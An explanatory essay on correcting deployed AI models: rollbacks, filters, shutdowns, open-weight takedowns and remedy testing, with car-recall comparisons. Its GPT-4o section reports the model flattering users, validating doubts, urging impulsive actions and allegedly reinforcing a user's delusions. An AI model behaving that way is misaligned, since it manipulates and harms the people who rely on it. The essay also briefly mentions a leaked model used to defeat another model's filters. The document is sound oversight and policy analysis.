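Privacy law provides an older precedent for taking a chatbot off a national market. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks while it made changes. The authority issued a similar order against the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025. That order covered DeepSeek's own service, so anyone in Italy could still download the company's open weights.

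### From a changed prompt to a shutdown

A legal order to correct a system does not specify how to do it. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists options for developers that host their own models, drawing on how cybersecurity teams respond to break-ins. A developer can block particular users, limit how often people use the model, restrict its features, ban certain uses or shut it down.

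Developers can combine these measures. For example, a developer might cut off everyone except a few vetted customers, such as emergency services, that would suffer most from losing access. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that each developer decide in advance who may order a correction and what should trigger one, with automatic triggers for failures that would spread before staff could meet. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) adds that such triggers need continuous logging and monitoring.

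O'Brien and colleagues were thinking of catastrophes, such as a model that helps people design pathogens. Their list doesn't include rewriting the system prompt, and it doesn't list rollback separately. Since then, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic have all changed prompts to stop more ordinary misbehaviour. The table ranks the measures by how much they take away from users.

| Measure | How fast it acts | Whom it reaches | What it may break |
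|---|---|---|---|
| Changed system prompt | Minutes to hours | Everyone whose conversations start with that prompt, but not API customers who write their own | Other behaviour, because instructions interact |
| Added filter | Hours for a simple rule, longer for a trained classifier | All traffic that passes through the host | Harmless conversations that resemble harmful ones |
| Restricted feature or user group | Minutes, if the company has built the switch | Only people who use the feature or belong to the group | Legitimate uses of the feature |
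| Rollback | About a day for ChatGPT in 2025 | Users of the current version | Repairs made since the old version, and software adapted to the new one |
| Retraining | Days to months | Users who move to the new version | Behaviour unrelated to the fault |
| Shutdown | Minutes | Everyone | Every product that depends on the model |

The invented classifier from the earlier calculation would make a poor filter. It caught 180 of 200 daily failures but wrongly flagged about 10,000 sound interactions. If the firm used it to block replies instead of flagging them for review, it would block more than 50 good replies for every bad one. A cruder rule is better for the gas problem. The software can answer any message that mentions a smell of gas with a fixed text that tells the customer to leave the burner off and gives the emergency number. A false alarm would only delay the customer by a few seconds.

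A firm can restrict a feature until it has a proper fix. Waymo recalled 4,488 robotaxis in November 2026 after they had entered closed freeway lanes 11 times. *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) reports that the company is keeping the cars off freeways until it has a final remedy. A firm with a chatbot could stop it from giving repair advice but still let it answer questions about deliveries and warranties. Recognising a request for repair advice is harder than recognising a freeway, though, and the restriction only works if the firm can do it.

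Shutting down a model is as quick as the lighter measures, but it becomes more disruptive the longer the model has been in use. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta took down Galactica, a model for scientific text, after three days. O'Brien and colleagues observe that neither had been available long enough for other products to depend on it. They warn that an abrupt shutdown could cause deaths or large economic losses in some industries, so customers need a fallback, such as a simpler system or a human operator.

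### GPT-4o in April 2025

In the best-documented rollback of a language model, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that it had not considered important enough to announce. The company had already released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in the year since its launch. It published two accounts of what went wrong with the withdrawn update. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* came out within days, and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) followed on 2 May with more detail.

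The update combined several changes meant to make better use of users' feedback, memory and newer data. One altered the reward signals, which score the model's replies during reinforcement learning so that training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes reward agreement, and the company believes the changes together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

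Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. In its first account, OpenAI blamed an overemphasis on short-term feedback. In its second, it described a combined effect of the changes and called this an early assessment, so exactly how much the thumbs-up signal contributed remains uncertain.

The combined update passed the checks that could have stopped it. Its scores on the standard test sets, including those for behaviour, generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, and no launch test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems. Users in a small trial liked the new version, and OpenAI gave this more weight than some expert testers' sense that something was off. Those testers were more worried about tone and style, and OpenAI had not explicitly asked them to look for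 sycophancy.

OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April, and it reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday staff had realised that the model was flattering people, validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. Late that night they changed the system prompt, which OpenAI says reduced much of the harm. On Monday they started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable. On Tuesday Sam Altman, the chief executive, posted that the rollback was complete for free users and still under way for paying users, as quoted in Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

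OpenAI then changed its launch process. It said it would treat behavioural problems, including those with deception, reliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when it can't measure them well. It began adding sycophancy tests, gave testers' impressions more weight, planned an optional early trial for some releases, and promised to announce even subtle updates and their known limitations. In its first account, OpenAI also promised users more control, including a choice of personalities.

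Five days from release to removal is quick by the standards of physical products. But neither account gives a rate of sycophantic replies for the faulty update, the patched prompt or the restored version, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much each step reduced sycophancy. A rollback also restores any faults in the earlier version, and GPT-4o had allegedly reinforced a user's delusions in March, before the update.

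The new launch checks also depend on someone detecting the problem in advance. A year later, OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4 missed the rise in replies that encourage emotional reliance.

### GPT-4o in August 2025

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu when it released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Many users objected. Some had built their working routines around the older model, and others wrote that they had lost a companion. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised within about a day that paying subscribers would get it back, and it returned within the week. API customers kept access throughout. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, with two weeks' notice. By its own count, about 0.1% of users were still choosing the model on a given day.

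OpenAI presented the August removal as an upgrade, so it was not a safety recall, but a recall would have meant much the same loss for users. Regulators can't simply treat the protests as evidence that the model was good for people, because the users most attached to a sycophantic model may include those it harms most. Sudden removal might also hurt those users. Doctors taper some drugs because stopping at once is dangerous. A provider withdrawing a chatbot could similarly announce a date, let people save their conversations, and put stricter filters on the old model in the meantime. If a fault might kill someone within the week, the provider would have to remove the model immediately and accept the harm of doing so.

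### Corrections that stop partway down the chain

OpenAI could roll back ChatGPT in a day because it ran every copy in use. Correcting a model is harder for its API customers, because many pin their products to a dated version so that its behaviour will not change without warning. Pinning protects them from bad updates but also blocks corrections. The developer can ask them to move, announce a date for retiring the old version, or filter its output. Moving them all at once would run hundreds of prompts on a model nobody has tested them with, which is how some of these faults arise.

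Correcting the parent model does not change a fine-tuned model's weights, so the fine-tuned model must be corrected separately. The software firm would have to repeat its fine-tuning on the corrected parent, which it can't do if it has deleted the old support chats to protect customers' privacy. If the chats helped cause the fault, as they may have here, training on them again would bring it back. A developer that hosts the fine-tuned model can at least find and disable it. O'Brien and colleagues include retracting particular fine-tuned models among their corrections, and advise developers to reserve the right to make corrections in their contracts.

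The share of use that a correction reaches can matter more than how well the correction works:

remaining rate = *c* × new rate + (1 − *c*) × old rate

Here *c* is the share of conversations that run on corrected configurations. Suppose a correction cuts dangerous replies from 80 to 2 per 1,000 conversations about a gas smell, and reaches 90% of these conversations. The overall rate is then 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 80 = 9.8 per 1,000, and about four fifths of the failures come from the 10% of conversations it doesn't reach. Making the correction perfect would lower the rate only to 8 per 1,000, while extending the existing correction to 99% of conversations would lower it to about 2.8.

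### Open weights

For a downloaded model, *c* is unknown because download counts do not show who is still running the model, and one download may serve many people or none. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open models from their framework because the restrictions would be "largely unenforceable". Williams and colleagues warn that modifications may carry greater risk when the developer has released the weights.

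The case for treating open release as irreversible is strongest for deliberate misuse. Someone who wants a dangerous ability will keep the version that has it, and can learn from a public warning about the fault which version that is. Matias and Zhang describe how University of Toronto researchers showed in June 2026 that publicly available models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. A developer could not switch off a model running on the infected machines.

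Hosts such as Hugging Face can partly withdraw an openly released model by removing it or restricting access to it, as Hugging Face did in 2022 with GPT-4chan, a model fine-tuned on hateful forum posts. This stops casual downloads and keeps the model from many companies that would never look for a copy elsewhere, but it doesn't remove copies that people already have. After Meta's first Llama model leaked in March 2023, Meta asked sites to take the files down, but copies kept circulating through file-sharing networks.

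Developers can also publish a patched version and notify users, as maintainers of open-source software do when they find a security hole. A software firm has good reason to install a patch that stops its assistant from giving dangerous advice, provided it hears about the patch. Someone would need to keep a list of the products built on each model, and if the list were incomplete, some firms would not be notified.

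Open weights have advantages for correction too. An outsider can reproduce a fault on the exact model, test the proposed remedy and publish the result without the developer's permission. No outsider could have done this with the GPT-4o update. The weights also stay the same until their user replaces them, so nobody suddenly loses a model.

A release is therefore irreversible in the sense that copies cannot all be recalled, but harmful use of those copies can sometimes be reduced. Takedowns and patches could remove much of the harm from accidents, where the people running the model want it corrected, but they do very little against people who intend harm. Closed models can have the same problem because thieves can steal their weights. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical scenarios, people use a leaked model to defeat the filters of a different, hosted model, and the hosted model's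 developer has to shut it down.

### Testing whether the remedy worked

Carmakers have more experience than AI companies with correcting software in products people already use. In December 2023, Tesla recalled all 2,031,220 of its US cars with any version of Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. NHTSA had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part. In its recall filing, Tesla accepted that the system's controls might not be enough to prevent such misuse.

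The remedy was a software update. According to the recall report quoted by Teslarati, a Tesla news site, the update made visual alerts more prominent, made Autosteer easier to switch on and off, and added checks on the driver. Drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention would lose the use of Autosteer.

The update reached almost all the recalled cars. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 1,821,966 cars (90%) as remedied in the first quarterly report and 2,007,492 (99%) by the end of 2025. It would be hard to reach this share with a recall that requires garage visits. But the figures only count cars that received the remedy and don't measure whether it worked.

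Within five months, NHTSA began to doubt that the update was effective. *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (NHTSA, 2024), which opened the agency's inquiry that April, cites 20 crashes of cars that already had the update. According to the agency's letter to Tesla, nine cars hit something in their path, six lost grip on a slippery road, and five crashed after the driver accidentally switched off the steering while the cruise control stayed on. Drivers had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. Tesla had also released other updates that seemed to address the same concerns, and NHTSA wanted to know why they were not part of the recall.

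Twenty crashes among some 1.8 million cars cannot show whether the remedy failed without the number of miles driven on Autopilot before and after the update. NHTSA's own test is more informative. With the driver-monitoring camera covered, its engineers found no difference between updated and original cars in when the warnings began. The test covers only one condition, but it is when a driver who isn't watching the road most needs a warning.

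Transport Topics' *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix* quotes Philip Koopman, who studies automated driving at Carnegie Mellon University, as concluding that Tesla had tried to get away with the smallest possible remedy. Tesla asked for confidential treatment of its entire first response, so NHTSA released no public version, according to the agency's *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request sent to Tesla* (2024). Outsiders therefore can't check the company's side. NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion since.

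Waymo's robotaxis raise the same question, except that no driver shares responsibility. In December 2025 Waymo filed a recall over software that could let its cars pass stopped school buses with their red lights flashing. It had finished updating all the affected cars on 17 November, three weeks before the filing. A year later NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles because most of the incidents it had identified happened after the updates were complete, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

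The update evidently did not eliminate the fault, but it may have reduced it. If most of the driving in the period came after 17 November, most of the incidents would too, even at a constant rate. Waymo replied that it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). A citation requires someone to notice and report the car, so this is weaker evidence than the rate of incidents per stopped bus, counted from the cars' own recordings.

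### Proof that a behavioural fault is gone

An AI provider that announces a fix should be able to show that the old configuration fails the test the new one passes. If the old configuration is restored and never recommends relighting the burner, the new one's pass doesn't show that the fix worked. The provider also needs to test on conversations that its engineers did not use to design the fix, since an instruction written around ten complaints will probably handle those ten even if it fails on others.

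The test then has to cover the configurations in use. For the appliance assistant, 150 runs under each of 200 retailers' instructions comes to 30,000 runs for a single model version, and each pinned or separately fine-tuned version needs its own set. The firm should add some instructions that no retailer has written yet, such as lines about saving customers money or closing queries quickly, because the next dangerous instruction will probably be worded differently from the last. It should also test harmless questions, because a correction that stops dangerous advice about gas may also make the assistant send an engineer for every blown fuse, and retailers would soon look for a way around it.

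After release, the firm would compare the rate of dangerous replies per gas-related conversation with the rate before, using the same judging model and instructions, and report what share of conversations the correction has reached. The firm can't justify leaving some customers exposed to a known danger to create a control group, even though a staged release would give a cleaner comparison. It can instead compare the old and new configurations on recorded conversations, which puts nobody at risk, and watch the live figures for anything the recordings missed. Someone other than the provider should be able to repeat the main test, because the provider chose both the remedy and the measure of success.

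The firm should state the limits of even a good result. It might be able to show that, on a given date and in the configurations it lists, fewer than one in 1,000 conversations about a gas smell produced dangerous advice. If a retailer adds a new line the following week, that result doesn't cover the new configuration. The firm therefore has to keep the test and run it before each new configuration goes live.
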